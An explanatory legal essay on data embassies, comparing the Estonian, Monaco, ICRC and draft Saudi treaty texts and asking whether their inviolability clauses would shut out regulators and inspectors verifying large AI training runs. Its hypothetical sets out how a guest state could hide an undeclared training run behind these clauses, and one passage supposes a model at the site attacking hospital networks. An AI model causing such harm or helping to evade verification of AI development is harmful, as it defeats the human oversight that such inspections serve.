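# Data embassy inviolability and the inspection of AI data centres

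## What a data embassy is and what AI inspectors would want from it

A data embassy is a data centre, or a marked-off part of one, that stands in one state and that a treaty protects on behalf of another. The host state is the one where it stands, and the guest state is the one whose data, equipment or law it protects. Estonia opened the first one in a government data centre in Luxembourg, under a hosting agreement that the two prime ministers signed on 20 June 2017. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the data embassy without Estonia's approval. Several governments now want to offer similar protection to large AI data centres, which researchers on AI treaties expect inspectors to visit. Whether the protection would keep those inspectors out depends on who sends them and on what the guest state has agreed to.

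### Estonia's server room in Luxembourg

Estonia has 1.3 million people and keeps many of its government records in databases. Its land register exists only in digital form, and only the digital entry counts as evidence, according to the Estonian account in OECD's *Establishing the first Data Embassy in the world*. In April 2007, a wave of cyberattacks shut down government, bank and media websites, and Estonia had to cut itself off temporarily from the outside internet. It blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 raised the worse possibility that a military attack might destroy the main servers at home, Talmazan reports in *Why this tiny Baltic nation is building a digital embassy*.

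*Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026) reports that diplomats at first carried hard drives of state data to Estonian embassies abroad. A drive preserves the data up to the day of the copy, but no one can run a land register from it. In 2014 the government tried a commercial cloud. Together with Microsoft, it copied the president's website and the State Gazette, the official record of Estonia's laws, to Microsoft's Azure service. Microsoft's *Groundbreaking project assesses public cloud for a more resilient Estonia* (2015) called the concept viable and technology "the easy part". Microsoft had a commercial interest in the project, but Estonian officials also saw the law as the difficulty. Siim Sikkut, then the government's chief information officer, said that Estonia wanted full jurisdiction over its data and that no private cloud company could provide it.

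Luxembourg owned data centres certified at Tier 4, the highest grade, which means they keep running through unplanned faults. Estonia had none of that grade, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the "data embassy" concept*. Estonia rents a dedicated space in Luxembourg and fills it with its own machines, at a cost in 2019 of 200,000 to 300,000 euros a year. The first four databases moved there in June 2019. e-Estonia, the state's showcase for its digital services, lists ten in total: the court file system, the treasury system, the State Gazette, and the registries of land, land boundaries, businesses, residents, taxpayers, identity documents and pensions. All are copies of systems that run in Estonia, some updated in real time and others at intervals.

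The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 already protects embassies. Estonia could have claimed that its servers were covered too, but nobody knew whether a court would agree. Ian Walden, a professor of information law at Queen Mary University of London, thought the convention could be read to cover data held abroad, but in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* he called the enforceability of its rules "somewhat doubtful". Laura Kask, the chief legal officer in the Estonian government's information office, said in the same article that Estonia wanted a treaty because it "didn't want to be the first to go to court".

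In the preamble to their agreement, Estonia and Luxembourg call the Vienna Convention "not sufficient" as a framework for hosting data. The two governments have since described the agreement differently. The Estonian account for the OECD says the two countries agreed to "expand" the convention, and Sikkut told Talmazan that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". Luxembourg's foreign ministry took a narrower view when it sent the agreement to parliament. Its memorandum, printed in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017), describes privileges modelled on those of a diplomatic mission, but says that the data centre is not legally an embassy and that the convention does not apply to it.

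The treaty text favours Luxembourg's reading. Its article on protection places the premises "within the territory of Luxembourg", and Luxembourg's law supplements international and EU law in governing the agreement. Estonia can still cite the preamble's reference to "the spirit of the Vienna Convention" when a clause is unclear, but its rights come from the hosting agreement. Another pair of states could therefore write more or less protection into their own agreement, or include an exception for inspectors.

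### Inviolability, immunity and whom a treaty binds

Inviolability bars the host state from entering, searching or otherwise interfering with a place, and obliges it to protect that place. Immunity is narrower and exempts property or a person from legal process, such as a lawsuit or a seizure order. If a supplier won a judgment against Estonia and asked a Luxembourg bailiff to seize the servers as payment, immunity would block the request. If a safety inspector only wanted to look around the room, Estonia could refuse on the ground of inviolability but not immunity. The agreement makes the room and the stored data inviolable and gives the equipment immunity. According to the memorandum in the Chambre des Députés bill, the agreement gives people neither protection, so a technician who works in the room gains no special status from it.

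That technician may not work for either government. The operator, the company or agency that runs the machines, can be a separate party with its own records and its own exposure to the courts. At the Luxembourg site, the operator is an Estonian state agency, the Centre of Registers and Information Systems, and Luxembourg's state computing centre provides the space. AI computing would often involve a private firm. The Saudi plans, for instance, depend on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle, according to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*.

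A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Estonia's agreement obliges Luxembourg to keep its officials out of the room, but it places no obligation on France or an international organisation. France may still have to respect the room's protection on other grounds. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model*, 2026), Mando Rachovitsa of the University of Nottingham treats the hosting agreement as a two-state regime of its own kind and examines the duties of third states separately, under diplomatic law, the law of armed conflict and the principle of sovereignty.

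The same rule limits inspectors, because a guest state that has not joined a treaty on AI has no obligations to them under it. A host state that has joined such a treaty and also signed a hosting agreement may have promised to let inspectors in under the treaty and to keep them out under the agreement.

### From backup copies to AI computing

Monaco is smaller than Central Park in New York and has no room for a backup site at a safe distance from the original. According to LawNet's *Data Embassies*, it signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021. Bahrain instead issued a decree in 2018 that lets foreign customers of its cloud centres keep their data under foreign law. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 would extend the idea to computing, with three types of hub for foreign workloads.

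Both Gulf states hope to sell protection to other countries, whereas Estonia was buying it for itself, as Internet Policy Review observes. The host gains investment but must "permit intrusion into its sovereignty", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors*. Guest states have their own reasons to look abroad. At Davos in January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister spoke of countries that lack the water and energy for the data centres they want, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026). In March, drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed why a state might want copies of its data in another country, and also the risk of keeping those copies in the Gulf.

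The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes four tiers, from secure backup to "capability", meaning access to AI computing that a state cannot build at home. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) offers governments a framework for negotiating such arrangements. Both papers call the wider kind of arrangement a digital embassy, but the question of who may enter applies to data embassies and digital embassies alike.

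Announcements have continued through 2026:

- India and the United Arab Emirates agreed in January to explore digital embassies, as New Kerala's *India, UAE to Explore 'Digital Embassies' for Sovereign Data Security* (2026) reported.
- Ukraine is negotiating with Luxembourg and other countries over a data centre with a status like an embassy's, according to Finance.ua's *Україна планує створити за кордоном дата-центр для державних даних*. Ukrainian law would not apply inside it. Keeping the host's officials out and applying the guest's law are separate concessions, and a host can grant one without the other.
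- Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister said in October that his government was drafting a regime under which large cloud companies could operate "under a separate international legal framework", in Trend's *Kazakhstan plans data embassy regime to attract global tech giants* (2026).

The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted in July that at least 15% of nations in volatile regions would have formal data embassy agreements by 2029, up from "only a few" today. This forecast is a guess about what governments intend. The signed data embassy treaties on public record in autumn 2026 appear to be Luxembourg's two, with Estonia and Monaco, and both cover ordinary government data. Agreements for AI data embassies are still at the stage of drafts, frameworks and talks.

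### Why proposals for AI agreements include inspections

Researchers use "AI agreement" to mean a treaty that would limit the development of advanced AI or require states to report it. Many proposals focus on training, the long computation that produces a model, because the size of a training run roughly indicates how dangerous the model might be. A state that secretly broke such a limit could gain an advantage over those that kept it, so the parties would want verification, a way to check on one another without relying on trust.

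*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) bases its scheme on accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. A verifier can hope to count them because they are physical objects from a narrow supply chain. The verifier first locates the chips, then sets aside sites too small to matter and asks each remaining site to account for its chips' working hours. A site passes if its unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run.

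Much of this could one day happen remotely, through devices in or beside the chips that report on location and use, but most of those devices need years of development. Inspectors could start visiting data centres at once to count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart argue that such physical access can often replace the missing technology. They assume that governments badly want an agreement to work, so their paper is better evidence of what inspectors could do than of what states would accept. They also note that a national regulator could use many of the same methods. A host state with its own AI rules might therefore ask for the same access as an international body.

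As of autumn 2026, no AI agreement in force provides for inspections of this kind. Scher and Thiergart wrote about future treaties in 2024, and a treaty that would send international inspectors into AI data centres is still a proposal. The inspectorate that would employ them does not exist.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a guest state has 1,000 racks in a host state, each with 72 accelerators, for 72,000 in total, and a cloud company operates them. The hosting agreement copies Estonia's clauses: host officials need the guest's approval to enter, the equipment has immunity, and everything the guest stores on the machines counts as its archives. Only the guest holds the decryption keys. *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat 'digital bullseye' risk* (Davison, 2026) includes this feature of data embassies in its account of Gartner's forecast.

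The guest has said publicly that the site runs finished models for its public services. Other states suspect that it is training a large new model there without declaring it. Officials from the host's AI regulator want to enter under the host's law. If the relevant states have joined an AI agreement, a team from the inspectorate also wants to enter.

If each accelerator sustains 10^15 calculations a second, a round figure for recent hardware, the site performs 7.2 × 10^19 a second. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 calculations, and this site would reach that total in about 39 hours. A training run a hundred times larger would occupy every machine for roughly 160 days. The guest could also cheat using only part of the site. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips could be networked for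 one large training run, and 5,000 accelerators would fill only about 70 of the 1,000 racks.

A single visit to count machines would therefore establish the site's capacity, but not what the accelerators computed last month. To find that out, the inspectors would want records of past workloads, a way to test whether the records are true, and probably equipment that stays on site after they leave. They have no interest in the guest's tax files or population register, but those may be stored on the same machines as the evidence, and the copied clause protects both equally.

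## What the inviolability clauses protect

Estonia's agreement protects the room, the machines, the stored data and the communications in separate clauses, each with its own conditions, so a guest state can lose one protection and keep another. For example, the clause on data might not cover a company's training log, even though the log is in a room that host officials may not enter. The full text appears in the ratification bill before the Chambre des Députés, Luxembourg's parliament. Most of the protective wording follows Articles 22, 24 and 27 of the Vienna Convention, which cover embassy premises, archives and communications respectively.

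### The room and the machines

Article 3 of the agreement makes the premises inviolable and exempts them from search, requisition (a taking by the state for public use), attachment (a freeze on behalf of a creditor) and execution (a seizure to satisfy a judgment). No administrative, judicial, military or police authority may enter without Estonia's approval, except in an emergency. Article 22 of the Vienna Convention protects embassies in almost the same terms. The host's agents may enter only with the consent of the head of mission, and the premises and their contents are immune from the same four measures.

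Both texts also oblige the host to protect the premises. The convention requires "all appropriate steps" against intrusion and damage, which leaves room for argument about what is appropriate. Article 4 of the agreement is more specific, requiring Luxembourg to protect the Estonian premises as well as it protects itself. According to the foreign ministry's memorandum to the Chambre des Députés, the building will meet NATO's standards for physical security.

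The larger difference is what counts as premises. The convention covers buildings and parts of buildings that serve "the purposes of the mission", whoever owns them. A mission represents its state, negotiates and reports home, and a spare copy of the land register does not obviously serve any of those purposes. The agreement avoids this problem by defining the premises as a dedicated data-centre space that Luxembourg provides for Estonian data, information systems and equipment, so Estonia does not have to show a diplomatic purpose. But the definition covers only space that Luxembourg provides, so Article 3 would not apply to a hall that Estonia rented from a private data-centre company.

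Article 5 gives the equipment and licences "immunity from every form of legal process". The convention has no separate clause for machines and treats them as property on the premises. The agreement defines equipment narrowly, as assets that Estonia owns and uses to store data and information systems. In the hypothetical case, a cloud company operates the 72,000 accelerators. If the company also owns them, they are not the guest's equipment under this definition. They may also fail the storage condition, because accelerators calculate rather than store data.

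The guest could reply that Article 5 treats anything the guest installs and needs to run the data centre as a state asset. That argument would be stronger for machines the guest had bought than for machines the company had brought. The definition also appears to require the two governments to agree on the equipment, so a host could object to thousands of accelerators before they arrived.

### The data

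Article 24 of the Vienna Convention makes the archives and documents of a mission inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". It does not define archives, and it was written when files were kept on paper. Eileen Denza, who wrote a standard commentary on the convention, argues that the article must cover cyberspace and computer storage outside the host state, because otherwise it could not keep modern records confidential. *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025) quotes her with approval and adds that most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a handbook on international law and cyber operations, took a similar view of remote interference with diplomatic archives.

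These arguments would not have solved Estonia's problem. Article 24 protects the archives of the mission, but the land register belongs to the authorities in Tallinn, not to an embassy. Article 6 of the agreement therefore protects the archives of the state. It treats all data and information systems "stored by the Republic of Estonia in the premises" as archives of the Republic and makes them inviolable. This protection does not depend on whether a running database resembles a document or whether a diplomat ever handled it.

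In exchange, Estonia accepted a limit on where its data is protected. The convention protects a mission's archives anywhere, but Article 6 protects Estonia's data only inside the room. If an Estonian official copied the business register onto a laptop and left the laptop in a Luxembourg hotel, the agreement would no longer protect that copy as an archive, and Estonia would have to rely on another rule.

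### The communications

Article 27 of the Vienna Convention obliges the host to permit and protect a diplomatic mission's free communication for official purposes. It allows codes and couriers and makes official correspondence inviolable. Article 6 of the agreement gives the data embassy's official communications the same treatment as a mission's and entitles Estonia to use any code and encryption.

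A further paragraph forbids any censorship or restriction of communications "of the premises" and protects their confidentiality, but omits the word "official". Read literally, it would cover everything that passes over the site's cables, including a company's training data and the traffic between its accelerators and another data centre during a training run. On a narrower reading, it only spells out the rules on official communications that come just before it. Its examples, which include magnetic tapes, diskettes and films, favour the narrower reading because they suggest that the drafters were thinking of documents rather than network traffic.

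### Why the treaty text stands alone

If Luxembourg's foreign ministry is right that the Vienna Convention does not apply to the data centre, Estonia cannot rely on the convention for protections that the agreement lacks. These include the inviolability of archives wherever they are and the personal immunity of diplomats.

Even without a special treaty, general international law usually shields state property that serves public functions from seizure by foreign courts. But that rule only gives immunity from seizure, so a safety inspector could still enter the room if Article 3 did not forbid it.

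If the two governments could not settle a disagreement about a clause by negotiation, three arbitrators would make a binding decision. Under the customary rule for interpreting treaties, they would start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith and in light of the treaty's purpose. The preamble's mention of the Vienna Convention might support Estonia's reading of an ambiguous word, but it could not add an article that the treaty lacks.

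### What Luxembourg changed for Monaco and the Red Cross

Luxembourg has since reused the Estonian text twice, and each time it altered the protection. The government's memorandum on the Monaco agreement, in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022), repeats the statements about embassy status, the Vienna Convention and natural persons almost word for word. The treaty itself differs in several ways:

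- **Entry.** Monaco's official representatives, its authorised agents and its judicial authorities may enter, and Luxembourg may not obstruct them. Officials of Luxembourg and of any foreign body need Monaco's consent. Estonia's version bars only the officials of Luxembourg.
- **Immunity.** The data and equipment have immunity from execution, which covers seizure. Estonia's equipment has immunity from every form of legal process.
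- **The protected party.** "Monaco" means the state, its departments and any entity that the state designates. Estonia's version has no such definition.

The last change could matter most for AI, because a state might designate a private company. But the preamble is evidence against that reading, since it describes the agreement's purpose as protecting data that Monaco holds in the exercise of its powers as a sovereign state.

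The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) obtained broader terms in its agreement with Luxembourg, signed on 1 June 2022 and in force since 5 September 2023. The ICRC depends on confidentiality to reach the prisoners it visits and the victims of war it helps. The agreement supports an ICRC delegation that works on digital questions. Raab-Gray and Marelli, who both work for the ICRC, trace its definitions of data and equipment to the Estonian agreement and show how the new text widens them.

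The ICRC may use a government data centre or rent space directly from a commercial one, and the protection applies in either case. The protected equipment includes machines that process data as well as those that store them, virtual machines, cabling and private networks, whether or not the ICRC owns them. Luxembourg must also refrain from interfering "by cyber means", which the agreement does not define. Raab-Gray and Marelli take it to cover remote access, surveillance and any disruption or alteration of data. Data in transit to or from the data centre are also inviolable, so Luxembourg may not intercept them.

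The clause on archives is the broadest. It covers all data and equipment that the ICRC owns, uses or holds, wherever they are. The ICRC's servers therefore count as archives, as do its files on a cloud provider's machines. If a guest state copied this clause for an AI site, the accelerators there would be inviolable as archives as well as immune as equipment.

Raab-Gray and Marelli are defending protection for their own employer, and some of their reasons do not apply to states. International organisations have no territory on which to keep their data, and their privileges exist so that they can do their work. A leak of the ICRC's medical files could expose survivors of sexual violence to further harm. A guest state with ordinary computing needs would find it harder to justify such broad protection, though it could still point out that Luxembourg has already accepted the wording.

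The ICRC agreement protects the data centre but does not state whether the site counts as the organisation's premises. Raab-Gray and Marelli argue that dedicated servers in a marked-off part of a commercial data centre could qualify, but that shared servers holding many customers' data would not. The organisation's data on shared servers would still be inviolable as archives. On this reasoning, a guest's own fenced-off racks in an AI data centre could count as its premises, but accelerators rented by the hour in a mixed cluster would not.

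### Saudi Arabia's three hubs

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would go beyond state data and offer companies foreign legal protection. The Saudi communications regulator, CST (2025), published the draft on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), a hub is a data centre in Saudi Arabia or a physically isolated and clearly marked section of one. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) notes that the term "AI" appears only in the title and that the rest of the draft uses "advanced technologies".

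The Private Hub comes closest to Estonia's data embassy. Only the guest state would use it, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes the draft as offering "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack". This list goes beyond the Luxembourg treaties by including staff and the "technology stack", which could cover accelerators and software regardless of who owns them or whether they store data. The bilateral agreement would define which immunities and privileges are "appropriate". O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, describes the premises as closed to Saudi authorities except in emergencies.

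In an Extended Hub, a private operator would run the site under the guest state's law. Law firms disagree about whom the operator would serve. O'Connell says it would host data for the guest state, while Clyde & Co says it would host for itself or its subscribers. The notice from CST, the regulator, supports Clyde & Co's reading, since CST aims this type of hub at large AI and cloud companies with customers around the world.

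The firms also read the protection of Extended Hubs differently. Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) reports that the provisions for Private Hubs apply to Extended Hubs unless the parties agree otherwise. CMS says the wording only hints at this and is unclear. If Al Tamimi is right, a company could get embassy-style protection for its computing by default, provided that a guest state signed the bilateral agreement and took responsibility for the company's compliance.

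In a Virtual Hub, a Saudi-based provider would instead host customers' content under the law of the country where each customer is based, and that country's courts could order the provider to disclose or preserve the content. Saudi Arabia would have to approve the foreign state but would not need a treaty with it. None of the summaries lists immunities for the building or its staff, so the site appears to remain an ordinary Saudi data centre, with foreign courts having jurisdiction over its contents. Saudi authorities would also keep the power to act against harmful uses.

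| | Private Hub | Extended Hub | Virtual Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The guest state alone | An operator and its subscribers | Customers of a Saudi-based provider |
| Basis | Bilateral agreement | Bilateral agreement and a separate agreement with the operator | Saudi approval of the provider and the foreign state |
| Foreign law that applies | The guest state's | The guest state's | That of the customer's home country, for customer content |
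| Immunities | Staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack, as the bilateral agreement sets out | The same by default, according to Al Tamimi; unclear, according to CMS | None listed |

The draft does not yet appear to be law. It would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette. Introl, a vendor, reported in its blog post *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* that the final text had not appeared by the end of 2025, and expected it in early 2026. News coverage up to late September 2026 does not report that the law has been enacted, but its status remains unconfirmed. Even if the law passes, the immunities at each hub will depend on a bilateral agreement that nobody has published.

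### Are a company's model weights a state's archives?

Suppose the cloud company in the hypothetical case rents half of the racks to a private AI developer. The developer trains a model there and keeps the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model) and the training logs, which record what the machines ran and when. An inspector would want to see both, but the guest state claims them as its archives.

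The hosting agreement copies Estonia's clause, which covers data that the state stores. In Luxembourg, an Estonian state agency runs the machines, so the state clearly stores the data. Here a private company created and saved the files for its own business, so the natural reading of the clause excludes them. The guest could cite Luxembourg's memorandum, which describes the clause as covering the data hosted in the centre and does not mention who stored them. But the ministry expected the centre to hold only Estonian data, so it had no reason to distinguish data by who stored them.

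Other templates would help the guest more. Under Monaco's definition, the guest could designate the developer as one of its entities and argue that the developer's files belonged to the guest. The guest would still have to explain how a commercial model served its powers as a sovereign state. That would be easy for a model that a ministry had commissioned to process tax returns, but hard for a chatbot that the developer sold abroad. The ICRC's wording includes data that the protected party merely uses, so a guest that ran the developer's finished model in its public services could claim the weights on that ground alone.

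Where the wording leaves doubt, arbitrators might ask who controls the data. This test draws on *Bancoult (No. 3)*, a 2018 UK Supreme Court case. WikiLeaks had published a cable from the American embassy in London, and a campaigner for the exiled Chagos islanders wanted to use it as evidence against the British government. The court had to consider whether the cable was still protected as part of the embassy's archives. Raab-Gray and Marelli report that the legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias derive a rule for international organisations from Lord Sumption's judgment. Under this rule, data stop being part of an organisation's archives once it shares them and gives up control, which Buchan and Tsagourias define as the ability to access, modify, delete or transfer the data.

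Under this definition, an organisation does not need exclusive control of its files, so a cloud provider can process them without ending their protection. Raab-Gray and Marelli cite the Tehran hostages case of 1980, in which the International Court of Justice held that Iran was still violating the American embassy's archives while militants had the documents. The case is weak support because the militants had taken the documents by force, whereas a state that hires a cloud provider has chosen to share its data. A court could treat that choice differently.

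Under the control test, the guest's own records, such as the population register, remain archives when the cloud company runs the servers, as long as the guest can still read, change, delete and move them. The test is harder to apply to the developer's files, because it deals with a protected body that passes its own data to an outsider, and the developer is an outsider that has brought its data into a protected site.

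If only the developer can open or delete the weights, the guest does not control them and its claim fails. But in the hypothetical case, the guest alone holds the decryption keys. The developer's software must read the weights during training, so in practice the two would share control, which may be enough to support the guest's claim. A guest could arrange shared control by requiring every tenant to give it administrator access. The developer would then have to trust a foreign government with the power to copy or erase its most valuable asset, and might prefer to go elsewhere.

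A state's control over data may also be insufficient to make them part of its archive. The rule from *Bancoult* covers how data lose their protection, so it does not establish that a data centre tenant's files become part of the state's archive whenever the state can open them. Raab-Gray and Marelli accept control without ownership as a basis for protecting an organisation's "property and assets", but they do so because this helps the organisation to carry out its mandate. That reason would not apply to a tenant's commercial AI model.

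The logs could have more than one legal status. According to Raab-Gray and Marelli, a protected body's archives include information it receives as well as information it produces. If the guest's ministry required the developer to file its training logs, the ministry's copy would probably be a state archive once the ministry stored it at the site. The developer's own copy would not become one just because the ministry had a duplicate. The cloud company might hold a third set of records, such as bills for computing time, at an office far from the data centre.

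In a Saudi Extended Hub, it might not matter whether a company's weights and logs count as archives. The draft lists "data" and "technology stack" among the things that may receive immunity, so a bilateral agreement could name the weights and logs without calling them archives. Under the Estonian model, Article 3 bars the host's officials from the premises regardless of who owns the files inside, so they may not enter to inspect weights even if those weights fail the archives test. Whether the weights count as archives matters more once a copy leaves the premises, or when an authority can order someone outside to produce one.

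## Whether host-state inspectors are shut out

Luxembourg's inspectors may enter the Estonian data embassy only if Estonia approves first or an emergency threatens safety. A suspected breach of an AI rule by Estonia meets neither condition. Luxembourg can start arbitration or end the agreement, but a large training run could finish before either took effect.

The host's law still applies inside a data embassy. The parliamentary committee report in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023) gives tax rules as an example. A host could therefore require every data centre on its territory, including data embassies, to report large training runs. But if the guest reported nothing, Article 3 would stop the host from going in to check.

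### A regulator, a customs officer and a police officer

In the text before the Chambre des Députés, Article 3 bars entry by any "person exercising any public authority". The article names administrative authorities, which include an AI regulator. Even if a statute allows the regulator's staff to enter any private data centre in the country, they would still need Estonia's approval to enter the data embassy. A private auditor hired by the regulator would need it too, because the auditor would be exercising public authority on the regulator's behalf.

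A customs officer who wants to compare the accelerators in the racks with the import papers also needs approval, because she is an administrative official. But she could have opened the crates at the airport without approval, because Article 5 gives immunity to equipment that Estonia has "put in place on the premises" and the agreement has no customs clause for equipment in transit. The Vienna Convention, by contrast, exempts a mission's official goods from customs duty.

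A judge's warrant ordinarily allows police to enter premises even if the occupant refuses. But Article 3 of the treaty restricts judicial authorities by name and exempts the premises from search. If the police went in anyway, the search might be valid in Luxembourg's courts and still breach the agreement, because a state cannot excuse a breach of a treaty by citing its own law.

Only the authorised representative, whom Estonia names to Luxembourg through diplomatic channels, can give the approval. The site manager cannot let an inspector in unless Estonia has named him as that representative. The agreement sets no deadline for a reply and does not require reasons for a refusal. Because approval must come before entry, Estonia can keep inspectors out by not answering.

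Luxembourg would have one further argument that Saudi Arabia would not, because Luxembourg and Estonia are both EU members. EU law on market surveillance lets national authorities enter business premises to check products, including AI systems, and two member states cannot override EU law by a treaty between themselves. An inspector with this power could claim that it prevails over Article 3. Estonia could answer that the power concerns businesses that supply products, not a state's own records. The argument also applies poorly to large training runs, because the AI Act leaves enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models to the European Commission.

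### Fire and other emergencies

Article 3 presumes Estonia's approval "in case of fire or other emergencies" that require immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. The Vienna Convention has no such exception for embassies. The closest model is the 1963 convention on consular relations, under which a host may assume a consulate's consent in a fire or "other disaster requiring prompt protective action". "Emergencies" is broader than "disaster", so the clause might cover events that damage nothing in the building.

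Suppose a model running at the site is attacking the host's hospital networks. The host could fairly call that an emergency, since people are in danger and someone has to act at once. The guest would reply that the general words take their meaning from the example before them, so they cover only physical hazards like fire. The drafting history gives the guest some support. According to the committee report in the Chambre des Députés file, the Estonian site was to have no internet connection, so the negotiators had little reason to think about attacks launched from inside it.

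Even in this case, the host would not need to enter the room if it could stop the attack by cutting a cable in the street. But Article 6 forbids restrictions on the site's communications and contains no emergency exception, so the host would need a separate justification for cutting the cable.

An undeclared training run is a much weaker case for entering without the guest's approval. The model may become dangerous when the guest finishes and uses it, perhaps months later. The clause allows entry for protective measures, but the regulator wants to enter to get information. In the hypothetical case, a run of 10^27 calculations takes 160 days, which leaves plenty of time to ask for approval.

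It is also unclear whether the host may enter if the guest's representative can be reached and refuses. On one reading, approval is presumed only because there is no time to obtain it, so an express refusal defeats the presumption. On another, approval "shall be presumed" whatever the guest says, because a fire can spread to other tenants. The second reading makes better sense for a fire, but if the danger is from AI and is disputed, it would let the host enter on its own assessment. An arbitrator would probably ask for strong evidence of the danger.

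The premises and the archives stay exempt from search in any emergency, so a technician who entered could switch off the racks but could not copy the training log.

General international law also excuses a breach when it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. A host relying on this defence of necessity would have to show that the danger was imminent, but much of the evidence would be in the room it could not search.

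### Misuse of the site

Under Article 7, nobody may use the premises in a way that is incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with other rules of international law. A secret training run could break this rule, because the agreement exists to host Estonian data and information systems, and a chatbot that a company trains for sale abroad hardly fits that description. If the guest state had joined an international agreement on AI that banned the run, the run would also violate another rule of international law.

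Article 7 does not say that the premises lose their protection after a violation. The consular convention could have served as a model for such a rule, because it bars the host only from the part of a consulate used exclusively for consular work. Article 3 has no similar condition. Luxembourg could try to find one in the definition of premises, a space "meant for the purpose of hosting" Estonian data and equipment, and argue that a hall used entirely for commercial AI training no longer qualifies. This reading is strained, because "meant for" more naturally describes why Luxembourg provided the space than how Estonia uses it now. It would also let Luxembourg enter whenever it alleged misuse, even though it might have to enter first to find out whether the allegation was true.

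After militants seized the American embassy in November 1979, Iran made an allegation of this kind, accusing the United States of spying and of interfering in its affairs. The International Court of Justice held in *Case Concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980) that these accusations, even if true, could not justify Iran's conduct. Diplomatic law has its own remedies for abuse, and Iran had used neither of them. A host can expel a diplomat by declaring them *persona non grata*, and in a serious case it can break off relations and close the mission.

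A data embassy has no diplomats to expel. If an Estonian technician misused the servers, Luxembourg might be able to make him leave the country, but Estonia could still run them from Tallinn. Breaking off diplomatic relations would not by itself end the hosting agreement either.

Both sides can therefore rely on the Tehran judgment. The guest can argue that the agreement copies the language of embassy inviolability, so abuse should never justify entry, just as it never does for an embassy. The host can reply that the court was describing a system with effective remedies against abuse, and that a data embassy lacks the most important ones.

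In the host's view, general international law fills the gap by allowing countermeasures, in which a state suspends an obligation it owes another state to make that state meet its own. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, excluded the inviolability of diplomatic premises and archives from countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. If Luxembourg is right that the data centre is not an embassy, that exclusion may not protect the data centre.

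Countermeasures are probably the host's best legal argument for entering without consent, but the argument has weaknesses. Countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible, and an inspector can't forget on demand what a training log revealed. The host must also lift them once the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a tribunal that can bind both sides. A guest could therefore halt the training, go to arbitration and insist that the inspectors leave.

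A more recent dispute directly concerns the ban on entry. In April 2024, Ecuadorian police broke into Mexico's embassy in Quito to arrest Jorge Glas, a former vice-president with corruption convictions, to whom Mexico had granted asylum. Ecuador said that Mexico had misused the embassy by sheltering him and that he might soon flee. Mexico sued at the International Court of Justice. In May 2024, the court declined to order interim measures because Ecuador had promised to protect the embassy, and left open whether the raid was lawful. It does not appear to have ruled on that question since. Even a ruling for Mexico would apply to Luxembourg only by analogy, because the case is based on the Vienna Convention.

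### Arbitration and termination

If the host cannot enter and negotiation fails, the host can go to arbitration over the guest's breach. Each state has two months from the request to appoint one arbitrator, and the two arbitrators choose a third as president. If a seat is still empty after three months, either state can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to fill it, so an uncooperative guest could delay the start of the case by more than three months. The agreement sets no deadline for the decision and does not mention interim orders, although the tribunal writes its own procedure and might allow them.

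Estonia and Luxembourg might have to take a dispute about inspection under the AI Act to the Court of Justice of the European Union, because EU law is part of the law governing their agreement and EU members may not take disputes about EU law to an outside tribunal. The court ruled against Ireland in 2006 for taking a dispute with Britain over a nuclear plant to such a tribunal.

Either state can also end the agreement without giving a reason, but termination takes effect 24 months after written notice. In that time, the site in the hypothetical case could complete four consecutive runs of 10^27 calculations and begin a fifth.

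The 1969 convention on the law of treaties offers a faster route. If one party to a treaty between two states commits a material breach, the other may suspend or terminate the treaty, normally after at least three months' notice. A secret training programme might count as a material breach if it defeated the purpose of the agreement. But the guest could object, and the two states would then have to settle the dispute by peaceful means, which would lead them back to arbitration.

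Termination does not entitle the host to inspect the archives or equipment either. Under Article 10, Luxembourg must hand them over only to Estonia's authorised representative, even after the agreement has ended. If Luxembourg cannot identify one, it must protect them as it protects its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia appears.

Embassy law can let a host state in much sooner. In April 1984, someone inside the Libyan embassy in London fired on a demonstration and killed a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher. British police surrounded the building but did not enter. The government broke off relations with Libya, gave the occupants a week to leave and searched the building after they had gone. Britain could set such a short deadline because it was closing a diplomatic mission, whereas Luxembourg has agreed to wait two years.

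The agreement gives no immunity to people, so a private company's technician at a data embassy lacks the protection that an embassy's diplomats have. The host's police could question him at home, and a court could convict him of breaking a law on AI training. The prosecutor would still have to prove what the machines had computed without seizing the logs from the data embassy.

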